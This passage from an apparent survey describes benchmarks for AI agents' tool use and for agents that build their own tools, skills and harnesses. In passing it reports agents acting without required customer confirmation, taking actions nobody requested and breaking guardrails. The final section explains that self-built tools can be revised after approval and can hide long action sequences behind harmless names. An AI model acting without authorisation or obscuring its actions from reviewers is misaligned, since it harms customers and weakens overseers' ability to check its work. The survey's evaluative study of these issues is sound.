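The simplest check compares the form of the model's call with this reference. A plain text comparison would reject a call that gives the status before the month, even though the order doesn't matter. Checkers therefore parse the call into a syntax tree, which separates the function's name, its arguments and their values, and compare the parts. According to *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* (2026), this method accepts reordered arguments and formatting changes but still enforces types. The number 11 would therefore fail where the function expects the text "2026-11". The check takes almost no computation and gives the same result every time.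 However, it fails a model that finds the payments with a different but equally suitable tool, unless the author listed that tool. It also doesn't cover anything after the call, so a model that gets back 61 payments and tells Ana there were 50 would still receive full marks.

Running the call and checking the result is more forgiving, because any call that works will pass. A call can also pass by luck. If every failed payment in the test database dates from November, a call that leaves out the month still returns the right rows. Answers from live services change over time, so *Notation Matters* (2026), a comparison of formats for tool definitions, excluded some test categories.

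For a task with many steps, a benchmark can ignore the individual calls and compare the final database with the one a correct run would produce. This lets the agent use any sequence of calls that produces the right result. But the comparison can't detect actions that don't change the database, such as looking up the addresses of customers unrelated to the request. And when the correct response is to change nothing, an agent that does nothing will match the reference.

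When a task has no single correct call or final state, another language model can grade the answer or the whole transcript. *MCP-AgentBench* (Guo, Xu and colleagues) has a judge model compare each final answer with a reference and return a pass or a fail. It avoids finer grades because nobody can verify them objectively. This method accepts any sensible route to the answer, but the judge model has its own weaknesses. The judge was OpenAI's o3-mini, which was also one of the ten models it graded. Some questions are about facts that change, so a correct answer today may differ from the reference, which was correct when written. *ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) uses no model judges because of their cost and biases.

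*UniACE* (2026) combines the methods by giving a judge model the strict matching rules of a syntax-tree checker, including the rule that `get_weather` and `Get_Weather` are different names. The judge can then find the calls in a messy transcript, but it may not give the same verdict each time.

### Single calls: API-Bank and the Berkeley leaderboard

API-Bank, from 2023, was among the first benchmarks to grade tool use by level of difficulty. At the first level, the tool is already identified and the model only has to call it. At the second, the model has to find the right tool in a collection before calling it. At the third, it has to plan several searches and calls to meet a broad request. API-Bank is now mainly of historical interest, but later benchmarks kept this progression and added many more tools.

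The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), from the project that produced Gorilla, became the usual test of whether a model can write correct calls. Patil, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, introduced syntax-tree scoring so that the benchmark could cover thousands of functions without running them all. The first version used expert-written tasks in several programming languages, and the second added functions and requests contributed by users. The third has 4,951 cases, 3,951 with a single turn and 1,000 with several, according to *LoopTool* (2025). In the multi-turn cases, the benchmark checks the state of the simulated system after every turn. The fourth version added tests of web search, memory and sensitivity to prompt format, according to EvalScope's *BFCL-v4*.

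Some BFCL cases offer the model only functions that don't fit the request, and the correct response is to make no call. This test is important for an agent with many tools, because a model that always calls something will eventually call the wrong tool.

Patil and colleagues found that the best models of 2025 did very well on single calls but still had trouble with memory, long tasks and decisions that depend on earlier results. Guo and colleagues argue that scoring call by call can rank models in the wrong order. They cite reports from users who found Claude 3.7 Sonnet better than GPT-4o at complex jobs with tools, although the BFCL ranking suggested otherwise. Such reports are weak evidence, but Guo and colleagues' own test also favored Claude 3.7 Sonnet. On 600 requests that involved 33 MCP servers, it succeeded 48.7% of the time and GPT-4o 27.8%. Both models worked in the same simple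 loop of reasoning and calls.

A BFCL score also needs a label stating which task categories it covers. *Notation Matters* used the single-turn categories with expert-written tasks and the multi-turn categories. *Behavior Knowledge Merge in Reinforced Agentic Models* used the expert-written and user-contributed tasks. Two papers can therefore report "BFCL" results for the same model based on tasks that only partly overlap.

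### Customers, policies and databases: the τ-bench family

τ-bench (τ is the Greek letter tau) adds a customer, a rulebook and a database that the agent can damage. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built it at Sierra, a company that sells customer-service agents. A language model plays the customer from instructions that the agent can't see. The agent has a written policy and a set of tools. The retail part has 115 tasks and 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. The airline part has 50 tasks and 13 tools, six of which can.

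In one retail task, a customer named Mei Davis wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one of the two actions on an order. If she has to choose, she wants whichever saves her more money, and she wants to hear both amounts. The agent has to look up the order, find the cheapest versions, work out that the return saves $54.04 and the exchange $41.64, tell her both amounts, and file the return. It passes if the final database is identical to the reference and its messages contain both numbers. Yao and colleagues point out that passing doesn't prove the agent behaved properly. The policy requires the customer's confirmation before a return, but an agent that files the return without asking leaves the same database.

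The best agent at launch, based on GPT-4o, completed 61.2% of the retail tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. Yao and colleagues read 40 of its failed retail runs and found that four failed because the benchmark's instructions for the customer contained a typo or an ambiguity. In 55% of the other 36, the agent filled in a wrong argument or gave the customer wrong or incomplete information. In 25% it chose the wrong kind of action, often because it ignored a rule. In most of the rest it did only part of what the customer asked, such as correcting the address on one order when all of them were wrong.

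Removing the policy from the agent's prompt lowered GPT-4o's retail score only from 61.2% to 56.8%, so it had completed most of those tasks by common sense, and its score was a poor measure of whether it could follow a company's rules. In the airline domain, where the baggage rules depend on cabin class and membership, its score fell from 33.2% to 10.8%.

By 2026 the original domains had become much easier for the best models. Sierra puts the ceiling for text agents at about 85%, a level that Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 had reached. *MUA-RL* (2025) describes the second version, τ²-bench, which added 114 telecom tasks in which the customer also has tools, so the agent may have to guide the customer through a repair. In the third version, Sierra corrected faulty tasks in the older domains, which makes scores from before and after the corrections hard to compare.

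The third version also added a harder domain, a simulated bank whose rules fill 698 documents. Sierra's *τ-knowledge* reports that a task involves 18.6 documents and 9.5 tool calls on average. When the benchmark was released in March 2026, GPT-5.2 passed 25.5% of the tasks on the first attempt. Even when models were given the relevant documents, the best result was only about 40%, so searching was not the only difficulty. Some months later, before the GPT-6 models came out, GPT-5.5 led with 37.4%. Many models carried out the expected actions correctly but then did something nobody had requested, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as replacing a card. More skill with tools does not fix this, because the agent also has to know when to stop.

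### Succeeding every time

A company that handles thousands of refunds needs an agent that gets the same request right repeatedly. Yao and colleagues proposed a measure of this called pass^k (read "pass hat k"), which is the chance that all of k separate attempts at a task succeed, averaged over the tasks. An older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It suits programming problems, where automatic tests can pick out the good solution, but an agent usually gets only one attempt at a customer's request.

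To estimate pass^k, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. Then

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Suppose an agent attempts a task four times and succeeds three times. The four attempts form six pairs, and in three of them both attempts succeeded, so the estimate of pass^2 for this task is 3/6, or 0.5. Its pass@2 would be 1, because every pair contains at least one success.

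An agent with a high average success rate can score much lower on this measure. If an agent has a 90% chance of success at a task and its attempts are independent, its chance of succeeding eight times in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43%. The same calculation gives about 2% for GPT-4o, which averages 61% in retail, but Yao and colleagues measured just under 25%.

The calculation goes wrong because it treats all the tasks as equally hard. If an agent always completes six of ten tasks and never completes the other four, its average and its pass^8 are both 60%. If it instead had a 60% chance at each of the ten, its pass^8 would be under 2%. GPT-4o was between these two cases, with some tasks it could nearly always do and others it completed only some of the time. Users can plan around the first kind of agent much more easily than the second, because they can avoid giving it the tasks it fails.

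On τ-knowledge, the average score rose by a little under half between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, from 25.5% to 37.4%, while consistency, measured by pass^4, more than doubled, from 9.3% to 20.6%. Researchers still use the measure, for example in *CAST* (August 2026), a paper on training agents for long tasks. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying consistency because its long conversations let errors build up.

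Repeated runs of τ-bench vary less than repeated days at work, though. The customer's instructions and the database stay the same, and only the wording of the messages changes. For this reason, an extension called τ-trait gives the simulated customers different personalities. Neither benchmark includes service outages, such as a payment service going down.

### Hundreds of servers: ETOM, MCP-Bench and MCP-Universe

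τ-bench gives its agents about fifteen tools. An agent that works through MCP may have to choose from far more, and several may do the same thing. Dong and colleagues built ETOM from 491 real MCP servers with 2,375 tools, and divided its 2,075 tasks into five levels of difficulty. (These levels grade the tasks, and have no connection with the five levels of tool use.)

| ETOM level | Tasks | What the agent has to do | Best score at launch |
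|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 781 | Find the right tool for a direct request | 80.7% |
| L2 | 773 | Find a suitable tool where several overlap | 60.2% |
| L3 | 327 | Chain tools on one server | 82.6% (F1) |
| L4 | 103 | Chain tools across two to four servers | 55.1% (F1) |
| L5 | 91 | Recognise that no available tool can do the job | 81.3% |

To handle overlap, Dong and colleagues sorted interchangeable tools into 95 groups and accept any tool from the right group. This fixes the main weakness of matching against a reference, but it took a good deal of work by models and human checkers. For chains they use F1, which balances the share of needed tools the agent chose against the share of its choices that were needed. If a task needs four tools and the agent picks three of them plus two others, it found 3/4 of the needed tools and 3/5 of its picks were right, which gives an F1 of 0.67. L3 appears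 easier than L1 because of this partial credit, which means an agent could still score well without ever getting a whole chain right.

ETOM supplies invented outputs instead of running tools, so every lab can repeat the test without access keys, but agents never encounter a timeout, a rate limit or a garbled reply. The scores therefore measure how well an agent plans which tools to use. ETOM could show whether the agent that sends Ana's 61 emails would choose both the bank's server and the card provider's, but not what happens when the email service rejects the 31st message.

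MCP-Bench, by Wang and colleagues, connects agents to 28 live servers with 250 tools for subjects such as finance, travel and medical research. Each of its 104 tasks requires one, two or three servers and also comes with ten that the agent doesn't need. The requests are deliberately vague about method. In one, a user preparing a presentation on drug resistance in melanoma asks for influential papers, clinical trials that are still recruiting, and reports of side effects, all with real identification numbers. The agent has to work out which databases to search.

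Software checks whether each call names a real tool, fits its schema and runs without an error. OpenAI's o4-mini then grades how well the agent completed the task, chose its tools and planned its work. It grades five times, with the criteria in a different order each time, because the order can affect a judge's grades. The overall score weights the software checks and each of the three grades equally.

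GPT-5 came first among 20 models with 0.749. Nearly all models pass the software checks nearly all the time, which raises every total, so this score doesn't mean that GPT-5 completed three quarters of the tasks. The weakest model, Llama 3.1 8B, named a real tool in 96.1% of its calls and scored 0.428 overall, but the judge gave it 0.261 for fulfilling the task. GPT-5 received 0.677 for the same criterion and 0.339 for working efficiently and in parallel. By 2025, then, even small models could write valid calls, and the differences lay in planning. OpenAI's models took the top three places, and an OpenAI model had both written the tasks and graded the answers. The ranking may be right, but a judge from another company would make it more convincing.

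MCP-Universe (Luo, Shen and colleagues, 2025) has 231 tasks on 11 servers with 133 tools, according to Dong and colleagues' comparison of benchmarks. According to the same comparison, MCP-Universe gives models the right tools at the start, so it doesn't test the search for tools that makes up much of ETOM. The models tested in the ETOM and MCP-Bench papers, including GPT-4.1 and GPT-5, are now several generations old, so the results are more useful for showing which tasks were hard than for judging current agents.

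### How errors add up over a long task

GPT-5 made about 79 calls per task on MCP-Bench. If a task succeeds only when every call does, and each call succeeds with probability p regardless of the others, then a task of n calls succeeds with probability p^n:

| Success per call | 5 calls | 20 calls | 80 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 2% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 20% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 45% |
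| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 92% |

Scores on single calls are a poor guide to performance on long tasks, partly because small differences in accuracy compound over many calls. A model that improves from 98% to 99% accuracy per call looks almost unchanged on a single-call test, but its chance of completing an 80-call task more than doubles. To complete a 20-call task 90% of the time, a model needs about 99.5% accuracy per call.

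The formula's assumptions don't hold for real agents, so it can overestimate or underestimate how often they fail. On MCP-Bench, 99.1% of GPT-5's calls ran without an error, so by the formula about half of its 79-call runs would contain at least one failure. But a failed call usually returns a message, and the agent can correct the call and carry on. The errors that matter are those the agent doesn't notice or can't undo, and the software checks don't measure how likely these are. The checks count a call as a success if it runs without an error, even if it fetches the wrong month's payments.

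Errors also come in clusters. If the agent assumes that the bank labels unsuccessful payments "failed" when the bank's word is "returned", every later step will be based on that mistake. For a given average error rate, clustering means that more tasks finish without any error, but the rest go badly wrong. Dong and colleagues saw something like this at L4, where agents lost track of earlier results or the user's conditions as they moved between servers, and their later choices drifted further from the request.

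In ETOM's single-server chains, F1 for one combination of model and harness fell from 70.2% on two-step tasks to 43.1% on seven-step tasks. Dong and colleagues report the same pattern for other models. F1 isn't a probability of success, so the drop can't confirm the formula, but it shows that length alone makes tasks harder, even when no tool fails.

### Open command-line work: Terminal-Bench

Terminal-Bench gives the agent a shell and a problem, and the agent chooses which commands to run. The first version, led by Stanford University and the Laude Institute, appeared in May 2025 with 80 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Agentic Coding*. The second followed in November 2025. *Terminal-Bench* (2026) describes its 89 tasks, each with its own environment, a human-written solution and tests that check what the agent produced. The human solution proves that the task is possible, a proof that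 some benchmarks lack. The best agents scored under 65%.

The maintainers then made the benchmark harder. According to Terminal-Bench, when version 3.0 was released, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 34.4%, Claude Fable 5 33.8% and Claude Opus 4.8 21.1%. The current version, 4.0, has 66 tasks from fields such as software, science, security and hardware. In September 2026 Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ran each task three times and found average success rates of 59.1% for GPT-6 Astra, 52.0% for Claude Fable 5.1 and 49.0% for Claude Opus 5. Anthropic and OpenAI have since released newer flagship models.

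Artificial Analysis also tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 39.9%, 5.5 points more than at the release of version 3.0. The model was the same, but the maintainers had since dropped some tasks, repaired others and changed the limits on time and computing power, and a different organisation ran the test. A five-point gap between two models tested on different versions of a benchmark may therefore have nothing to do with the models.

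### What a score leaves out

Every number above describes a model and a harness together. On ETOM's L3 tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 53.1% with a harness that first picks a server and then a tool on it, and 82.6% with one that searches all the tools at once. A buyer who knew only the model's name could not tell which result to expect. (Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the harness measure this effect properly.)

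Benchmarks also become less useful over time. Terminal-Bench counts a task as saturated when every model class in the latest generation solves it five times out of five, because the task then no longer distinguishes between models. Version 4.0 removed two tasks for saturation, two because their solutions had become public, two because of refusals, and two because of quality or compatibility problems. A refusal lowers a model's score in the same way as a failure, even when the model could have done the work.

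If a benchmark's solutions are public, a model may have seen them in training. Terminal-Bench's files carry a canary string, a distinctive piece of text with a request that developers leave the files out of their training data, but this works only if developers look for it. Private tasks give better protection, and Artificial Analysis now assigns 45% of the weight in its overall index to tests with private tasks or answers. However, tasks can contain mistakes. Yao and colleagues found four faulty tasks by reading failed runs, and users of Terminal-Bench reported some of the 19 tasks that its maintainers repaired for version 4.0. Fewer people can look for such mistakes in private tasks, because outsiders can't inspect them.

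The largest gap in these benchmarks is in measuring harm. Benchmark builders like tasks that they can repeat from the same starting point, and tools with lasting effects make that difficult. Guo and colleagues kept 33 of the 369 MCP servers they started with, and excluded every server that has to store information between requests. ETOM never runs its tools. Even τ-bench, where an agent can change the database, gives a score of zero both to an agent that misses a refund and to one that refunds the wrong customer, although the second mistake is much worse for the company.

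AutomationBench-AA, which replaced τ-bench's banking tasks in Artificial Analysis's index in September 2026, penalizes some harmful actions. Its 657 private tasks, which Artificial Analysis runs with the software company Zapier, cover simulated business applications for areas such as finance, sales and staff records. An agent earns partial credit for each objective it completes, but breaking any guardrail reduces its score for the task to zero. GPT-6 Astra scored 68.5% under this rule. It completed every objective without a violation in 41.6% of the tasks, and Claude Fable 5.1 did so in 32.1%. The other tasks include both unfinished work and broken guardrails, so these figures don't measure how often the agents broke a guardrail.

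## Tests of models that build their own tools

Every benchmark in the previous section supplied the agent's tools. An agent at level 5 writes its own, so a test has to evaluate both the tool and the work the agent does with it.

### What counts as building a tool

An agent with a shell writes code all the time. If Ana's agent writes twenty lines of Python to add up November's failed payments and the harness then deletes the script, that script was throwaway code. To count as a tool, code must have a stated interface (a name, arguments and a description of the result), pass a test, stay in storage after the task ends, and be used on a later task.

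Later use is the condition most often unmet. The survey *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) sets the same condition, counting a change as self-evolution only if it persistently alters how the agent handles later tasks. This makes *Live-SWE-agent* (2025) a borderline case. The agent starts with little more than a shell and can write a new script at any step while it fixes a software fault. It may call that script many times during one repair, but this doesn't show that the script would help with the next repair.

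Besides building tools, agents can store skills and change their own harnesses. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) defines a *stored skill* as a folder of written instructions for a class of tasks, which may also contain scripts, templates and reference material. A skill without scripts is only a written procedure. A harness change might add a way to view images. Researchers test all three in much the same way, by comparing results on later tasks with and without the addition.

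### The cycle from need to revision

Ana's agent went through most of this cycle when it built `notify_failed_payments`:

1. *Notice the need.* The agent recognises that a job will come back and that no existing tool does it.
2. *Specify.* It chooses a name, arguments and a result. A tool that takes the month as an argument can work every month, while one with November written into it works once.
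3. *Write.* It produces the code.
4. *Test.* It runs the code on cases with known answers.
5. *Store.* The harness saves the code and a description that a later session can find.
6. *Retrieve.* On a later task, the harness offers the tool and the model recognises that it fits.
7. *Revise.* When the tool fails or the work changes, the agent edits it and tests it again.

Ana's tool failed in January because of a gap at step 4. A fuller test of the function that finds the previous month would look like this:

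```python
assert previous_month(2026, 11) == (2026, 10)
assert previous_month(2027, 1) == (2026, 12)
```

The agent tried only a case like the upper line, and code that subtracts 1 from the month passes that test. The lower line is a boundary test that would have exposed the fault before the agent stored anything. But an agent that overlooks January when it writes the code may well overlook it in the tests too, so benchmarks keep their own tests hidden from the model.

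### The systems of 2023

In *Large Language Models as Tool Makers*, a model wrote exactly one helper function per task and then used it to solve the task, according to *A Compute-Matched Re-Evaluation of TroVE on MATH* (Sesterhenn, Berlot-Attwell and colleagues, 2025). CREATOR added repeated rounds of writing, running and refining. CRAFT made the resulting functions more general, checked them, removed duplicates and retrieved them for later problems. According to Tang and colleagues, Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, saved code that had worked in the game and used the game's feedback to refine this skill library.

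Researchers mostly judged models that build their own tools by their accuracy on the final tasks. In *Library Learning Doesn't*, Berlot-Attwell, Rudzicz and Si (2024) object that accuracy can't show whether a system reuses the tools it built. A strong model can solve a problem from scratch while ignoring a useless library, and even an excellent library may not save a weak model from failing.

### Tool-Genesis: grading the tool itself

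In *Tool-Genesis*, Xia, Hu and colleagues (2026) grade the tool at several points before anyone uses it. They selected 86 public MCP servers with 508 tools in total. The model receives a description of what is needed but no interface, so it has to define the tools and then write a working server. They check whether the server starts, how closely its interface matches the original, and how well it performs on a share of 9,441 tests, some with invalid or extreme inputs. Finally, a fixed smaller model, Qwen3-14B, attempts tasks with the new tools and again with the originals, so that its own weaknesses don't count against the model that built the tools.

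Each model worked in two ways. In one pass, it wrote everything without running it. In a repair loop, it had up to ten steps in which it could run its code and fix it. The table gives the one-pass score and then the score with the loop:

| Model | Server starts | Interface match | Strict tests | Usefulness in tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 0.759 → 0.941 | 0.688 → 0.867 | 0.161 → 0.246 | 0.372 → 0.604 |
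| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.140 → 0.977 | 0.116 → 0.912 | 0.037 → 0.255 | 0.103 → 0.581 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.738 → 0.756 | 0.675 → 0.691 | 0.129 → 0.145 | 0.330 → 0.433 |
| Qwen3 235B | 0.333 → 0.971 | 0.320 → 0.722 | 0.108 → 0.212 | 0.287 → 0.472 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.000 → 0.326 | 0.000 → 0.285 | 0.000 → 0.058 | 0.000 → 0.181 |

When Gemini 3 Flash wrote servers in one pass, it failed mostly because they didn't start, and running the code fixed that. Getting them to behave correctly was much harder, and even with the loop, no model scored above 0.255 on the strict tests. These models, too, are several generations old.

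The tests are also more lenient than they sound. Half of each mark depends on whether the output has the right fields and half on how similar its text is to the expected output. A tool that reports 0 failed payments when there were 61 has the right fields and nearly the right text, so it would lose few marks. The last column needs care too. The paper's formula is, in essence,

usefulness = (1 − score with original tools) / (1 − score with new tools)

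If the solver scores 0.9 with the original tools and 0.6 with the new ones, the result is 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. But if it scores 1 with the original tools, the result is 0 however good the new ones are. Either the printed formula is wrong or the measure behaves oddly. Either way, the column is better for comparing models than for estimating how many tasks they completed.

Xia and colleagues dropped every server that needs outside credentials, so they don't test tools like Ana's, which logs in to a payment provider. They also don't test whether the agent that built a tool can store and retrieve it.

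An earlier benchmark from *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools* (2025) is much smaller, with 15 tasks in four fields and one tool per task, according to Xia and colleagues' comparison. They also report that its hidden tests include no invalid inputs and that the model doesn't have to design the interface. *AppSci-Bench* (November 2026) goes further by requiring models to build whole agents, including their own tests, from incomplete requirements. Each model builds its agent several times, and only the lowest score on each hidden test counts. If three builds score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 on a test, the model gets 0.3. This rule is sensible for stored tools because a user usually keeps a single build, with whatever faults it has.

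### Skills that agents write for themselves

Li and colleagues tested stored skills on 87 tasks in eight fields. Skills written by people raised the average pass rate of 18 combinations of model and harness from 33.9% to 50.5%. For three of the combinations, Li and colleagues also had the agent write its own skills before it started the task:

| Combination | Change with human-written skills | Change with self-written skills |
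|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.7 | +18.2 points | −8.1 points |
| Codex with GPT-5.5 | +19.7 points | −11.3 points |
| Gemini CLI with Gemini 3.1 Pro | +24.8 points | −11.5 points |

The transcripts showed several causes. Agents sometimes did not find the skills they had written, or put effort into writing them that they needed for the task. Some skills also presented errors as fact. But the test was hard for self-written skills, because the agent wrote them before it had any experience of the task and used them only on that task, so they could not save work on later ones.

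Finance tasks gave a similar result with less harm. In *Knowledge or Calculator?* (2026), the mean score was 0.366 without skills, 0.371 with self-written skills and 0.528 with human-written ones, over 5,280 evaluations of each kind. The human-written skills helped most in portfolio construction, where they included already validated solvers. In *FinSkillBench* (2026), agents other than those using Phi-4 loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of runs, but accuracy rarely improved. The agents were finding the skills, so the problem probably lay in what the skills contained.

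*Skill∞* (2026), published in October, describes a method that improves skills by revising them over repeated rounds. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, GPT-6 Luna passed 60.7% of tasks with these skills, 56.4% with human-written ones and 45.5% with none. With skills that the agent wrote without this process, it passed 42.9%, again fewer than with no skills. Human-written skills still did better in three of the eight fields, and the comparison covers only one model. But it shows that a model whose first drafts are poor may still be able to write useful skills.

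### Agents that rewrite their own harness

A model can also edit the program that runs it. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started four models with a 49-line harness that contained a short prompt, a shell and a basic loop. In each of five rounds, the model attempted 60 tasks from five benchmarks, read the full records and rewrote the harness, and then worked with the new version in the next round. Xu measured the results on separate tasks, alongside harnesses written by engineers (Claude Code for the GLM models and Codex for the GPT models):

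| Model | 49-line harness | Harness after five rounds | Engineers' harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 53.8% | 59.0% | 58.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.7% | 60.6% | 59.6% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 53.2% | 55.1% | 54.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 46.5% | 37.2% | 54.8% |

The gain for GLM-5.3-Flash is small enough to be chance. For GPT-5.6 Sol, nearly all the gain came from runs that had previously crashed or timed out. The original harness passed every command's full output to the model, and a very long output could end the task. On BrowseComp-Plus, a search benchmark that Xu had kept out of the five rounds, the score rose from 34% to 90%, mainly because the new harness cut long outputs short. The average score on four other new benchmarks barely changed. Much of the improvement therefore came from adding basic engineering that the starting harness lacked, which is useful but leaves little more of the same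 kind to gain. Over half of GLM-5.3's gain, however, came from tasks where it had previously given a wrong answer.

Treude and Baltes (2026), in *How Do Coding-Agent Harnesses Self-Evolve?*, tested smaller changes one at a time. They ran Claude Code with Opus 5.5 on 30 software issues and asked it after each session to propose improvements to its harness. It made 125 proposals. They had it carry out 24, and 11 of these produced something they could test on another issue. They also tested one change they wrote themselves. For each change, they compared five fresh sessions that used it with five that didn't.

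In seven of the 13 comparisons, the agents without the change ran into the relevant problem often enough to test whether the change helped. Of those seven changes, two eliminated the repeated work, one reduced it, and four made no difference. One successful change was a line telling the agent which test program a project used. All five sessions without that line first tried a program that wasn't installed, and none of the sessions with it did. But the same file also told the agent to run extra style checks, and the median session grew from 88 to 156 seconds. Across all the comparisons, the number of sessions that solved their issue changed by at most one, so the agents sometimes avoided repeated work without solving more issues.

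### When a tool pays for itself

Suppose that building a tool costs B tokens, that a task costs c₀ tokens without the tool and c₁ with it. The tool has paid for itself once the number of uses, n, satisfies

n ≥ B / (c₀ − c₁)

Suppose building a tool takes 30,000 tokens and the tool cuts a task from 5,000 tokens to 1,000. Each use then saves 4,000 tokens, so the tool has saved more tokens than it took to build only after the eighth use, when the agent has used 38,000 tokens instead of 40,000. Ana's chore is monthly, so its eighth use is most of a year away, and the January fault happens before then.

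The simple formula leaves out some of the tokens a tool uses. If the tool fails one time in five and the agent then does the job the old way, each use takes an extra 1,000 tokens on average. If the tool's description adds 200 tokens to every task and only one task in ten needs the tool, that adds another 2,000 per use. Together, these reduce the saving per use from 4,000 tokens to 1,000, so the tool needs 30 uses to save as many tokens as it took to build. Repairs use more tokens, as do tools that the agent builds and never uses again.

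Mak and colleagues recorded enough about their tool-building agents to check the economics. The token totals are averages per task:

| Benchmark and model | Tools built | Reused on a later task | Tokens, shell only | Tokens, with stored tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TheAgentCompany, Opus 4.8 | 21 | 12 | 264,000 | 249,000 |
| TheAgentCompany, GPT-5.5 | 12 | 6 | 377,000 | 436,000 |
| APEX-Agents, Opus 4.8 | 32 | 14 | 215,000 | 237,000 |
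| APEX-Agents, GPT-5.5 | 10 | 10 | 176,000 | 228,000 |

Stored tools reduced token use only for Opus 4.8 on TheAgentCompany, by about 6%, and the estimated cost per task fell from 37 to 35 cents. GPT-5.5 reused all ten of its tools on APEX-Agents, but its token use there rose by about 30%, the largest increase in the tests. Reusing a tool often doesn't help if each use saves nothing. One script for extracting text from documents ran 254 times, but current models can write such a script in a few lines, so c₀ was already low. A stored tool is more useful when the method takes a lot of work to figure out, as with a poorly documented payment system, or when a tested version prevents serious mistakes.

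### How reuse goes wrong

Agents often tailor tools to the one case they are working on. LEGO-Prover, a theorem-proving system, builds a library of lemmas, small proved results meant for use in later proofs. According to *LLM Library Learning Fails* (2025), the lemmas are too specific to help with other problems. Treude and Baltes saw the same problem in lists of tests that were failing before the agent changed the code. Two such lists for the Sphinx project named two tests each and described all other failures as new. Later sessions ran into different old failures and had to investigate them anyway. On an unrelated issue, one of the lists led four out of five sessions to do this extra checking, which no session had done without the list.

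A good tool is also useless if the agent doesn't use it. In *Harness Updating Is Not Harness Benefit*, Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026) separated the model that writes stored material from the model that uses it. Qwen3-32B, a weak model by current standards, loaded the available skills 25% of the time, compared with about 96% for strong models. It also drifted from the instructions more quickly during long tasks. *SkillJuror* (2026) notes from earlier work on large collections that an agent may also pick the wrong skill as its library grows.

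The writer mattered much less in this experiment. With the users held fixed, the best and worst of seven writers differed by at most 3.1 points on any of three benchmarks. On Li and colleagues' tasks, updates by the small Qwen3.5-9B raised scores by an average of 3.8 points, and updates by Opus 4.6 raised them by 2.3. This seems to conflict with Xu's finding that the weaker models rewrote their harnesses badly. A likely reason is that an agent can skip a bad skill but not a bad harness, and Lin and colleagues' writers could change only skills and, on one benchmark, prompts and memories.

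GPT-5.6 Luna compounded such an error over four rounds. In the first, it added a rule that deleted old messages when the history grew too long. In tasks that involved talking to a user, the rule could delete the user's request, and the agent then kept inspecting its surroundings until time ran out. Luna mistook these long runs for pointless repetition and cut the retained history further, from 480,000 characters to 48,000 over the next three rounds, and each cut made the fault worse.

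GPT-5.6 Sol had a milder version of this problem. While Xu was adapting its harness to a new set of tasks, it added a rule that made one category of tasks in GAIA2, an older benchmark, impossible to complete. The GAIA2 score fell from 47% to 38%. Xu had mixed in some old tasks to catch such damage, but none were from that category.

### Extra attempts, feedback or the tool itself

A system that builds tools usually makes more attempts than the baseline it is compared with, and it can often run and correct its code. Either advantage could raise its score even if it never reused a tool.

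The clearest test of toolmaking involves TroVE, a system from 2024. For each mathematics problem, TroVE generates 15 programs: five that ignore its library, five that write a new function for it and five that use a stored one. It then takes a majority vote on the answer. Its reported accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, was 20%, against 12% for the same model without a library. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues reran TroVE on 3,201 problems to see whether it reused its functions. The final libraries held 15 functions. Two of them, which test whether a number is prime or a perfect square, were reused in correct solutions, three times in total.

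They then removed the option to use stored functions but kept the 15 attempts. Accuracy rose in three of the four subjects they tried, and the increase was significant in two. Sesterhenn and colleagues gave the model without a library 15 attempts as well, and its accuracy rose from the reported 12% to 24%. TroVE reached 22% in their rerun and 25% after they corrected an error in how it counted votes. The remaining gap of one point was not significant, so nearly all of the original advantage came from extra attempts.

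LEGO-Prover's gains probably come more from feedback than from reusing lemmas. It built up more than 20,000 lemmas, but in the published logs of its successful proofs, exactly one appeared word for word in two solutions. When Berlot-Attwell and colleagues gave each problem a separate library, so that lemmas couldn't be reused across problems, the system solved only one problem fewer. They suggest that it gained from retrying lemmas after a proof checker had rejected them. The separate-library trial covered just 12 problems, so it is much weaker evidence than the TroVE result.

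Both cases involve old models. Berlot-Attwell and colleagues also point out that MATH may offer few chances to reuse tools, since standard libraries already contain the common functions. The 2026 results make the first objection less important. Mak and colleagues' agents reused their tools, often many times, and still had no measurable advantage over using a shell. Tool-Genesis can't settle the question, because its repair loop adds both attempts and feedback. A fair control would let the one-pass model write ten servers and keep the one that passes the most tests.

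The evidence for a real benefit is narrower. Treude and Baltes's single line about the test program worked in every session, and the sessions with and without it were otherwise alike. Lin and colleagues scored each task before the agent could learn from it, which rules out simple memorising. Qwen3-235B's score on software tasks rose by up to 19.3 points, while Opus 4.6 gained at most 2.6. Stored knowledge therefore seems to help most when it gives the model something it lacks but can follow.

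### Reviewing tools that did not exist yesterday

Someone can review each tool on a fixed list before an agent starts, but an agent that builds tools may write one and use it within the same minute. Approving tools by name doesn't help much, because the agent can revise `notify_failed_payments` in March and keep the name that Ana approved in December. The harness would have to tie her approval to the exact version of the code and request approval again after every edit.

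Stored tools also make the record of an agent's actions harder to read. When Mak and colleagues let agents store tools, the median shell call on APEX-Agents shrank from 12 lines of code to five. A stored tool usually runs under the same account as the shell, so it may not give the agent any new access, but it can replace a long, conspicuous series of actions with one harmless-looking name.

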